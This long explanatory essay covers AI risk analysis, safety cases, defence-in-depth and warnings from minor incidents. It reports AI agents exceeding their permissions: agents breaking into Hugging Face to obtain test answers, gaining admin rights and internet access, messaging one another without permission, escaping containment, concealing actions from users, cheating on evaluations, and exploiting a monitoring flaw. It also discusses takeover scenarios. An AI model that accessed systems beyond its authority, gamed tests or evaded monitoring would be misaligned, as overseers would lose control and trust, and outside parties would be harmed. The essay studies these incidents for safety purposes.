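Analysts start with a *risk model*, a chain of events that leads from an ordinary fault to a large loss. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 bulk changes to customer records each day, and in one of them it misreads the request and selects every customer. A limit on how many records a change can affect should stop it, but the limit fails 1 time in 100. Staff should then be able to restore the records from a backup, but the backup is unusable 1 time in 10. If these faults are independent, all three occur together once every 1,000 days on average, which is the rate assumed for the severe failure.

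Staff can measure each fault separately. They can count the assistant's misread requests, which occur daily, test the limit on a copy of the database, and practise restoring the backup. They can also use the model to find which repair would reduce severe failures most. If the backup failed only 1 time in 100, severe failures would occur once in 10,000 days.

The result is only as good as the list of chains, and a company can easily overlook one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 AI companies' policies for controlling catastrophic risks. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They concentrated on familiar categories such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

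Analysts must also estimate a probability and a loss for each chain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Oxford University, lists estimating severity and likelihood among the parts of risk analysis with unsolved problems. Most AI risk standards were written for systems with one narrow purpose, and the report finds little stable scientific consensus about general-purpose ones. The support company at least knows how often its assistant changes records, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the tasks people will give it, so even the first number in the chain may be a guess.

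### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Under the rule of three, the company would need three billion conversations without a failure. *Stratified sampling*, which divides conversations into groups and tests each separately, can reduce that number. If severe failures can arise only from changes to many records, which occur in one conversation in 1,000, three million simulated changes without a failure are enough. At one cent of computing each, the test costs $30,000 instead of $30 million.

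The saving depends on no other conversations being dangerous. If the company also tests three million of the other conversations and finds no failure, it can rule out only failure rates above one in a million. A rate just below that would still mean almost one severe failure a day.

*Extreme-value extrapolation* doesn't require any failure to occur in the test. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Developers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular harmful command to find the chance that a request will produce it, even if the model never writes it. They then measure how fast this chance rises among the most dangerous requests and extend the trend. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to rare behaviours of language models in 2025.

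Suppose the company tests 10,000 requests. The most dangerous 100 each have at least a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the command, the top ten at least one in 100 million, and the worst one in 10 million. Requests that are ten times as rare are therefore ten times as dangerous, which gives this rule:

share of requests with a chance of at least x = 10⁻¹¹ / x

If the rule holds for all requests, the average chance per conversation is 10⁻¹¹ × (1 + ln 10¹¹), or about one in 3.8 billion. The company would have reached that estimate with only 10,000 requests.

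But the estimate comes mostly from requests more dangerous than any in the test. If each further tenfold step in rarity raised the danger 20-fold instead of tenfold, the average would be about one in 540 million, seven times as high. Developers also have to know which command to look for, and the trend may not hold for circumstances missing from the test requests.

### Tests designed to provoke a failure

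Developers can also create conditions in which a failure is likely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests based on an incident in July 2026, when the company's agents broke into another firm's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added *honeypots*, tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after them in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

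Such tests quickly reveal a difference between two models because they make the failure common. They don't measure how often it occurs in normal use, as OpenAI acknowledges. Even under the test conditions, 100 attempts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

OpenAI similarly tested its containment by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions.

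A system that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an example from simulated evolution. A researcher tested each mutated digital organism in isolation and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. Reproduction rates stayed constant for a while and then rose again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Language models can often recognise conventional tests too, so a developer should trust a good result less if the honeypot looks artificial.

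### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must introduce stronger safeguards. Ability is much easier to measure than the frequency of a catastrophe, because completing a dangerous task once is enough to show that a model can do it.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

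Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks that use known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

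Stelling and colleagues think a company should first state its *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of a given loss that it will accept. The support company might accept a 1% chance a year of losing $20 million. Its current chance is 31%, so its safeguards would be inadequate by that standard. The company would then pair each warning level with a required safeguard, and stop development or release if it couldn't put that safeguard in place.

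METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies set conditions for halting, but Stelling and colleagues find many of the commitments vague. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would score 54%.

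The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. The criteria come from a proposal that one of the assessors helped write, which drew on nuclear power, aviation and other established industries. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company is careless, but it means outsiders can't easily predict when the company would stop.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to make a safety case for developing them as well as for releasing them.

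Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the system can't cause the harm. The support company could remove the assistant's permission to change more than one record.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent the harm even if the system could cause it. The company could rely on the record limit and the backup.
- **Alignment:** the system is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The company would have to show that the assistant reliably stays within what the customer asked for.

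The inability argument is the easiest to check, but a developer can no longer use it once the model becomes capable enough. OpenAI could not use it for Astra's cyber abilities after 1 September. The company relied instead on training Astra to respect restrictions, and on monitoring to stop Astra if it didn't. OpenAI itself judged that these measures made the release safe enough.

### Independent defences and shared failures

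Suppose the support company replaces its old safeguards with three better ones: a filter that screens each command, a stricter record limit and a more reliable backup. Each fails in 1% of dangerous changes. If they fail independently, the share of dangerous changes that gets past all three is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

With one dangerous change a day, a severe failure would occur about once in 2,700 years.

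All three defences may depend on the same customer list, however. If a software error merges all customers into one account, the filter sees a change to a single customer, the limit counts one record, and the backup has already stored the merged version. Suppose that 5% of each defence's misses have a shared cause of this kind. The share that gets past all three is then at least:

0.05 × 0.01 = 1 in 2,000

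Independent failures add less than one in a million to this. A severe failure would now occur about once every five and a half years, with a 17% chance in any one year. The two old safeguards already limited severe failures to one in 1,000 days, so the three better ones would only halve the rate. The expected loss would be $10,000 a day, compared with $20 if the defences were independent.

A fourth defence that used the same customer list would hardly help. Reducing the shared part of the misses from 5% to 1% would lower the rate to about one in 10,000.

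The company can check for shared failures by planting 6,000 dangerous changes in a copy of its system. It has to run every change through all three defences, even if one has already stopped it. If 5% of misses are shared, there is a 95% chance that at least one change gets past all three. If the defences are independent, the chance is 0.6%, so even one change getting past all three would be strong evidence of a shared cause.

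By the rule of three, a test with no joint failures would show only that the joint failure rate is below one in 2,000. Confirming a rate below one in a million would take three million planted changes. Staff should therefore also list the data, software and suppliers that each defence relies on, then disable any that defences share in the copy to see which defences fail together.

OpenAI protects Astra against misuse with the model's own refusals, automated filters, and later detection of suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The combined protection depends on how many of the remaining 8.5% would also get past the filters.

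Defences made of AI models may share weaknesses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a case where people can restrain one powerful AI agent only by using others. Those agents might be able to overpower humans if they all cooperated, so he suggests limiting their opportunities to coordinate.

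A flaw in monitoring can also disable that layer of protection for many actions at once. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this by late October.

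### Restricted access and the power to stop

Restricting access reduces the opportunities for failure and lets the developer choose the users. OpenAI initially gave Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people who defend computer systems. The public got a version with stricter safeguards.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five ways to restrict a model after release. A developer can exclude certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove functions, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its usage limit and people start running autonomous agents for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Preparing such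 exceptions makes it easier to act quickly. None of these methods works reliably once people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

Staff also need authority to stop a system before they are certain that something is wrong. OpenAI monitors its research and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

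An hour would be too long for the support company, because the assistant makes about 42 changes in that time that each affect many records, and one is enough to cause the severe failure. The company could instead hold every such change for an hour before it takes effect. This would give staff time to stop a dangerous change, but customers would have to wait for the harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies have reasons not to shut down an AI system even when they can. A shutdown can damage a company's reputation, cost it revenue and expose it to legal claims. Competitors that take more risks may also overtake it.

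### What the pauses and withheld releases of 2026 cost

OpenAI accepted some of these drawbacks in 2026. After the July incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to research, but gives no financial figure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

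A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed this training on 1 October with internet access barred, and announced this on 23 October.

In late September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. Nearly two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

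| Measure | Reported cost | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Length of the pause |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Nearly two months until the next version | Length of the delay |
| Monitoring of research with tools | About 20% of the computing being monitored | Amount of monitored activity |
| Safeguards on the released Astra | Some legitimate work slowed, paused or stopped | Number of harmless tasks flagged |

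Delaying a model's release costs the same whether or not the model would have caused a disaster. Suppose the support company has a new version of its assistant that would give a fifth fewer wrong answers, saving $4,000 a day. Delaying it for 60 days while staff investigate a possible danger costs $240,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $20 million failure by at least 1.2 percentage points. But if nothing goes wrong afterwards, the company won't know whether the delay was necessary.

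The cost of reviewing disputes about expensive orders, by contrast, varies with the number of disputes. The company can count the errors that reviewers find and stop paying for reviews if they find too few. Fixed costs are also harder for small operators to bear. A team that prepares safety cases for $2 million a year costs about half a cent per conversation at a million conversations a day, but 55 cents at 10,000.

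Monitoring is a running cost. If the support company spent 20% of its $10,000 daily computing bill on monitoring, it would pay $2,000 a day and would need to prevent a tenth of its severe failures to recover the money. OpenAI says the percentage varies substantially between kinds of work, so 20% isn't a standard price.

OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

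Competition makes it hard to rely on companies to accept such costs. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls OpenAI's decision to take more time a good one. But she says there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, and she doubts whether companies with a close competitor will weigh the risks as the public would like. A company that pauses bears the costs immediately but shares the benefits with everyone who might have been harmed.

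### Whether experience can prevent the gravest failures

Researchers disagree about whether developers can also learn to prevent AI catastrophes by trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if this method works, because companies already have strong reasons to fix the problems they see. He concludes that people who want to reduce extinction risk should prepare for cases in which it doesn't work.

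Wentworth thinks this can happen even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or deliberate deception. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages. The developers make the program fail silently, so the executive sees fewer errors while customers have as many problems as before. He believes training a model on human approval has the same effect, because it removes the faults people notice and leaves those they overlook.

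People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, a model designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. Testing how well the generator produces power would never reveal that danger. The harm from leaded petrol took decades to appear, so no short laboratory test could have shown it.

A commenter on the essay objects that Wentworth treats correction as something that either works or fails. Training on approval fixes some problems and hides others, so it may improve the chances of survival even if it isn't enough alone. Wentworth replies that companies will do such training anyway, so safety researchers add little by working on it. A developer could accept this argument about research priorities and still correct every fault it finds. Wentworth also makes the much stronger claim that relying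 on repeated correction will almost certainly fail to make human-level AI safe. His examples show how it could fail, but don't establish that failure is almost certain.

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, objects to the usual approach to product safety, in which a company builds a product, evaluates it and releases it if it passes. He argues that nobody can yet evaluate a finished AI system reliably, and that an advanced one could do serious harm during development. The July incident supports his second point, because it happened during an evaluation. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for released models would have prevented the incident. Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may still be useful in combination with others.

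Carlsmith agrees that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, but says people can learn from smaller failures beforehand. For example, they might catch an AI system trying to gain power and study how it happened. Engineers landed on the moon on the first attempt because they had learned enough in less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith thinks much of the dispute depends on whether such conditions resemble the critical situation closely enough. They might not if AI systems hide their motives from researchers.

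He also thinks people may be able to avoid some critical attempts. If no single AI system ever has the power to defeat humanity, survival never depends on any one system's motives. Preventing a group of systems from gaining such power is harder, especially if they run much of the economy and defend people against one another.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have more confidence in learning from experience. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before it controlled anything vital. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

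"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its users' intentions, as a speculative risk. This means that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. The paper also argues that the main defences should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can still stop the fraud. Similar protection for computer networks and infrastructure would help against both misuse and misaligned AI.

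The events of 2026 fit parts of each position. OpenAI survived a failure caused by its agents and built a new test from what it learned, as Carlsmith would hope. It also withheld a model that didn't stay within its authority reliably enough, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to behave. But the agents gained access to outside systems before anyone had judged them reliable enough to have it. People also noticed these failures, which makes them poor evidence about a system that hides its behaviour.

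The disagreement affects policy because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, partly by making powerful AI widely available to defenders. They oppose confining it to a few organisations because they think this would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to defend themselves. But they admit that openly available models could make an uncontrollable superintelligence more dangerous, if one is possible, and that no compromise between the two policies removes this conflict.

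## When minor harms warn of severe ones or add up to them

Correcting a minor fault also makes a severe failure less likely when the two share a cause, but a company can reduce most other minor harms without becoming any safer from disaster. Safety managers have believed since the 1930s that minor and severe failures have the same causes, or something like it. A company may hope this is true because preparing for severe failures is expensive, and correcting minor faults would then provide some protection for free. Harms that look minor in a single conversation can also add up to a severe loss for one person, one group or a whole society.

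### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set out the classic version of this belief in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated from accident records that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a serious injury.

Heinrich reasoned that chance largely decides how badly an accident turns out. A worker who slips on an oily floor may keep their balance, bruise an elbow or fracture their skull. The oil is the cause in all three cases, so cleaning it up prevents all three. On his figures, a factory with 3,300 such slips a year would have about ten serious injuries, and halving the slips would prevent about five of them. Because harmless slips are much more common, managers could discover the problem without waiting for a serious injury.

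The argument assumes that the accidents are of the same kind, and that preventing some of them doesn't change the share of the rest that cause severe harm. Heinrich wrote about similar accidents, but many managers applied his ratio to all the accidents on a site, even though preventing cut fingers doesn't necessarily prevent explosions.

### Few injuries before a disaster

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and caught fire. The refinery's injury rate had been low, and the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that managers had relied on that rate although it indicated little about the danger of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, and the precautions that prevent those, such as holding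 a handrail, don't keep flammable liquid contained.

Other minor events at the refinery were much more informative. The board found that liquid had risen too high in most earlier start-ups of the tower, and that there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack in the years before the explosion. Managers had not corrected the cause. These events injured few people, so they hardly affected the injury rate.

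*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), a review of earlier studies, argues that Texas City's pattern is common. The 2010 blowout of BP's Macondo oil well killed 11 people after the company had recorded six years without incidents or injuries. In a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991, fatality rates were higher where reported incident rates were lower, with a correlation of −0.82. Passengers also face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents.

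These correlations concern reported incidents, so dangerous workplaces may really have few minor accidents, or their staff may conceal them. Dekker and Pitzer give reasons to suspect concealment. Managers who have to answer for the number of incidents have an incentive to suppress bad news, and contractors may lose work if they admit to problems. After years of good figures, people can then come to believe that a disaster is impossible.

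Dekker and Pitzer conclude that the theory that minor and severe events share common causes has no empirical support, or at best very shaky support. The evidence is strong enough to discredit total incident counts as a measure of disaster risk. But some minor events do share a cause with severe ones, as the high liquid levels at Texas City plainly did.

### When a minor event is a warning

A narrower claim therefore survives: a minor event is a warning when it shares a cause with the severe one. The support company can apply this to the risk model from the previous section, in which a severe failure begins with a misread request for a bulk change and occurs only if both the record limit and the backup fail. The assistant misreads one such request a day, so over 1,000 days the company can expect:

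- 990 misread requests that the limit stops
- 9 that get past the limit but that staff repair from the backup
- 1 severe failure

This resembles Heinrich's ratio, because all 1,000 events begin with the same fault. The 990 are *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but didn't. They cost the company nothing, so they would come last in a list of problems ranked by past losses. But each misread request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $20 million loss, so preventing one saves $20,000 on average, as much as preventing 5,000 wrong policy answers.

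During the same 1,000 days, the assistant gives five million wrong policy answers. None of them can turn into a severe failure, so halving their number wouldn't change the risk of a severe failure, whereas halving the number of misread requests would halve that risk. The ratio of near misses to severe failures can also change, because a more reliable backup would prevent severe failures without reducing near misses.

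The triangle also depends on staff recording minor failures honestly. If managers judged their staff by the number of misread requests, and staff stopped recording two-thirds of them, the risk model would predict a severe failure every 3,000 days, although the real interval would still be 1,000 days.

### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The same test applies to AI agents that exceed their permissions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, most from tests or real use at AI companies. METR collected them for a report on risks in February and March 2026. In 25 cases, the agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal something, and in five of these the concealment might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its records, so METR thinks routine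 monitoring could have caught every case.

The list doesn't show how often agents misbehave. Almost half of the cases, 21, come from Anthropic's reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic published more detail. METR also left out most of the cheating in its own evaluations, where it found more than 100 dishonest solutions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had a series of lesser events in the two months before the break-in. This table combines the accounts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

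| Date | Lesser event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents that should have worked separately left one another messages, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed in late May, but training and testing continued |
| Late June | Agents gained administrator rights on an internal service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
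| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put the service out of action | Security staff closed one route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and contact with one another | OpenAI uncovered the activity only after another alert on 19 July |

The attack on Hugging Face began within three days of the last of these events. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance, although other staff had already seen them. OpenAI now says some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

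The lesser events and the attack shared several causes. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a task, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Security staff repaired the service in July but left these causes in place, and the agents soon found other routes.

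OpenAI did treat another set of minor events as a warning. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, the model published its results on a public website although a user had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only actions that staff judged low in severity.

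Access had resumed several weeks before OpenAI published this account on 20 July, so the company already knew how far a persistent model might go. Yet the evaluations that led to the attack ran without its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it reached that conclusion by examining an attack it already understood, and a new attack is harder to recognise.

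Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. A disclosure by its competitor OpenAI on 21 July alerted Anthropic, which began to review its records two days later. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

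Dekker and Pitzer note that people who know how an accident ended overestimate how well they could have predicted it, so the warnings may seem clearer now than they were at the time. Most of the cheating that METR found led to nothing worse, and a company that stopped work for every case would get little done. But staff can record every case with little effort and stop work only for the stronger warnings, such as an agent that crosses a security boundary or repeats its behaviour after a repair.

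METR wants companies to have independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the investigators would ask which training reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address it. An investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI calls the attack itself a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last one. The attack is a good warning of failures caused by agents that cheat, persist and cooperate without permission, but a much weaker warning of failures with other causes, such as a person deliberately using a model as a weapon.

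### Harm that builds up in one person

The support company measures harm per conversation, but one person may have many conversations. A typical customer might contact the assistant four times a year. With an error rate of 1 in 200 and a cost of $4 per error, that customer loses 8 cents a year on average. A shopkeeper who orders supplies through the company and asks ten questions a day gets about 18 wrong answers a year and loses about $72.

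The shopkeeper's losses may also compound. Suppose each wrong answer leads to a decision that makes the next one 20% more expensive, perhaps because the shopkeeper orders stock relying on a false returns policy. The 18 errors then cost $512 in total, seven times what they would cost without compounding. The most expensive error costs about $89, so a grader who looked at any one of these conversations would see a modest loss.

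Small harms can also build up in people's beliefs and decisions, where they are harder to undo than lost money, which the company can repay. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and other researchers of conversations that may disempower users, describes how someone who acts on a false belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it, and then base further decisions on those circumstances. The researchers compare this with people who "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades. In most groups of conversations where an assistant might distort a user's view of reality, the problem grew worse as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built on the answer.

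The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow the same person over months. Its argument about long-term compounding is plausible, but the data don't test it.

### Harm concentrated in a vulnerable few

An average can also hide large losses to a small group. The average wrong answer costs the support company's customers $4. That would be true if every error cost $4, but also if 999 out of 1,000 errors cost about $2 and one cost $2,000 because the customer needed the refund for rent and lost their home without it. In the second case, at 5,000 errors a day, five people would bear half the total loss.

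Suppose an update halves the cost of an ordinary error to $1 but raises the loss of the five worst-affected customers to $2,800 each. The average falls from $4 to $3.80, a 5% improvement, while those five customers lose 40% more. Eviction is also hard to reverse, so these five cases were never minor harms. The company classified them by the kind of error and overlooked the consequences.

Nobody has comparable figures for real chatbots, but two companies have published estimates of how many users may be vulnerable. OpenAI released its figures in October 2025, and *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

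| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
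| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. Some people may belong to more than one of OpenAI's groups. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the users' condition. OpenAI was also measuring its own product, and at rates this low even a few false positives could distort the figures.

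*Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mainly rated the potential for each of these outcomes. A case counts as severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user completely hands over moral judgement or personal decisions to it.

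They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages drafted by the assistant, often to partners or relatives, and then regretted them. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

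About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all traffic. The potential was also higher when users were more vulnerable. A single rate for all conversations would therefore understate the risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

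The problem seems to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated during that period and found an increase even within the riskiest subjects. They couldn't identify the cause. The models may have changed, but vulnerable people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot or to rate its replies.

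The classifications are also approximate. The model that graded the conversations came within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, so an error of one level could confuse moderate with severe. An earlier screening step discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The results cover only Claude.ai, whose users and models differ from those of other companies.

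### One error in many institutions

Suppose 100 companies each run an assistant like the support company's, and each has a 1% chance a day of a bad update that raises its error rate from 0.5% to 5%. Each bad update causes $180,000 in extra losses that day. If the companies use unrelated models, about one of them has a bad update on an average day, and five or more have one on the same day about once a year.

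Now suppose all 100 companies use the same model, and the supplier sends every update to all of them at once. The expected extra loss is still $180,000 a day. But on 99 days out of 100 there is no extra loss, and on the remaining day wrong answers that still cost $4 each add up to an extra $18 million across the companies, almost as much as in the support company's severe failure.

A shared error can also remove people's alternatives. If ten lenders each wrongly reject 5% of suitable applicants and their errors are independent, practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If the lenders instead share a model that wrongly rejects the same people each time, 5% of suitable applicants can't borrow from any of them. Each lender would report the same error rate in both cases, and each could reasonably regard a wrong rejection as minor because the applicant can try elsewhere.

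Sharing a model has some advantages. A fault that appears in 100 companies on the same day is easier to notice than one that appears in a single company, and the supplier can correct it everywhere at once. This helps most with sudden faults. A supplier may overlook a persistent error that disadvantages a small group for years, because no single company has enough cases to recognise it.

### Whether disruptions could add up to a catastrophe

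Kasirzadeh (2024) extends this reasoning to civilisation as a whole in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Philosophers such as Toby Ord have usually imagined it as a single decisive event, for example the loss of control over a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh proposes an additional, *accumulative* route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions and trust until a further shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

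Her argument depends on connections between systems. An error in one AI system can become the input of another, and damage to the economy can weaken the government that would have repaired it. As disruptions accumulate, society becomes less able to correct them, so each new one does more harm than the last. She compares the process with greenhouse gas emissions, each of which is negligible by itself.

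The support company could cross a similar threshold. Suppose its staff can correct 5,500 wrong answers a day. If the assistant gives 5,000 a day, they keep up. If the number rises by a fifth to 6,000, they fall behind by 500 a day, and after a month 15,000 customers are waiting. If some of those customers ask the assistant again and get more wrong answers, the backlog grows faster.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040, where AI has spread manipulation, insecurity and surveillance, destabilised the economy and eroded people's rights. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

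She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it does little to support the claim that the damage would be permanent.

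Critics may also say that the theory is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track how so many small disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, since it draws attention to connections that simpler accounts leave out. She proposes that researchers simulate these interactions and look for early signs of instability. But she does not specify the critical thresholds, and until someone can, almost any course of events short of collapse would be compatible with the theory.

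Her comparison with emissions also has a limit. Carbon dioxide stays in the air, where scientists can measure its concentration, but many minor AI harms don't accumulate because someone refunds the customer or corrects the record. The comparison fits better where damage persists, as it may with lost trust or skills. The scenario also relies on a cyberattack that would be a disaster in any society, so it is hard to say how much the earlier harms contributed.

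The argument supports monitoring certain harms more strongly than it supports expecting a collapse. Kasirzadeh recommends that different sectors have separate monitoring bodies and that these bodies share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Central oversight would still apply to the development of the most advanced AI.

### What to track besides the average

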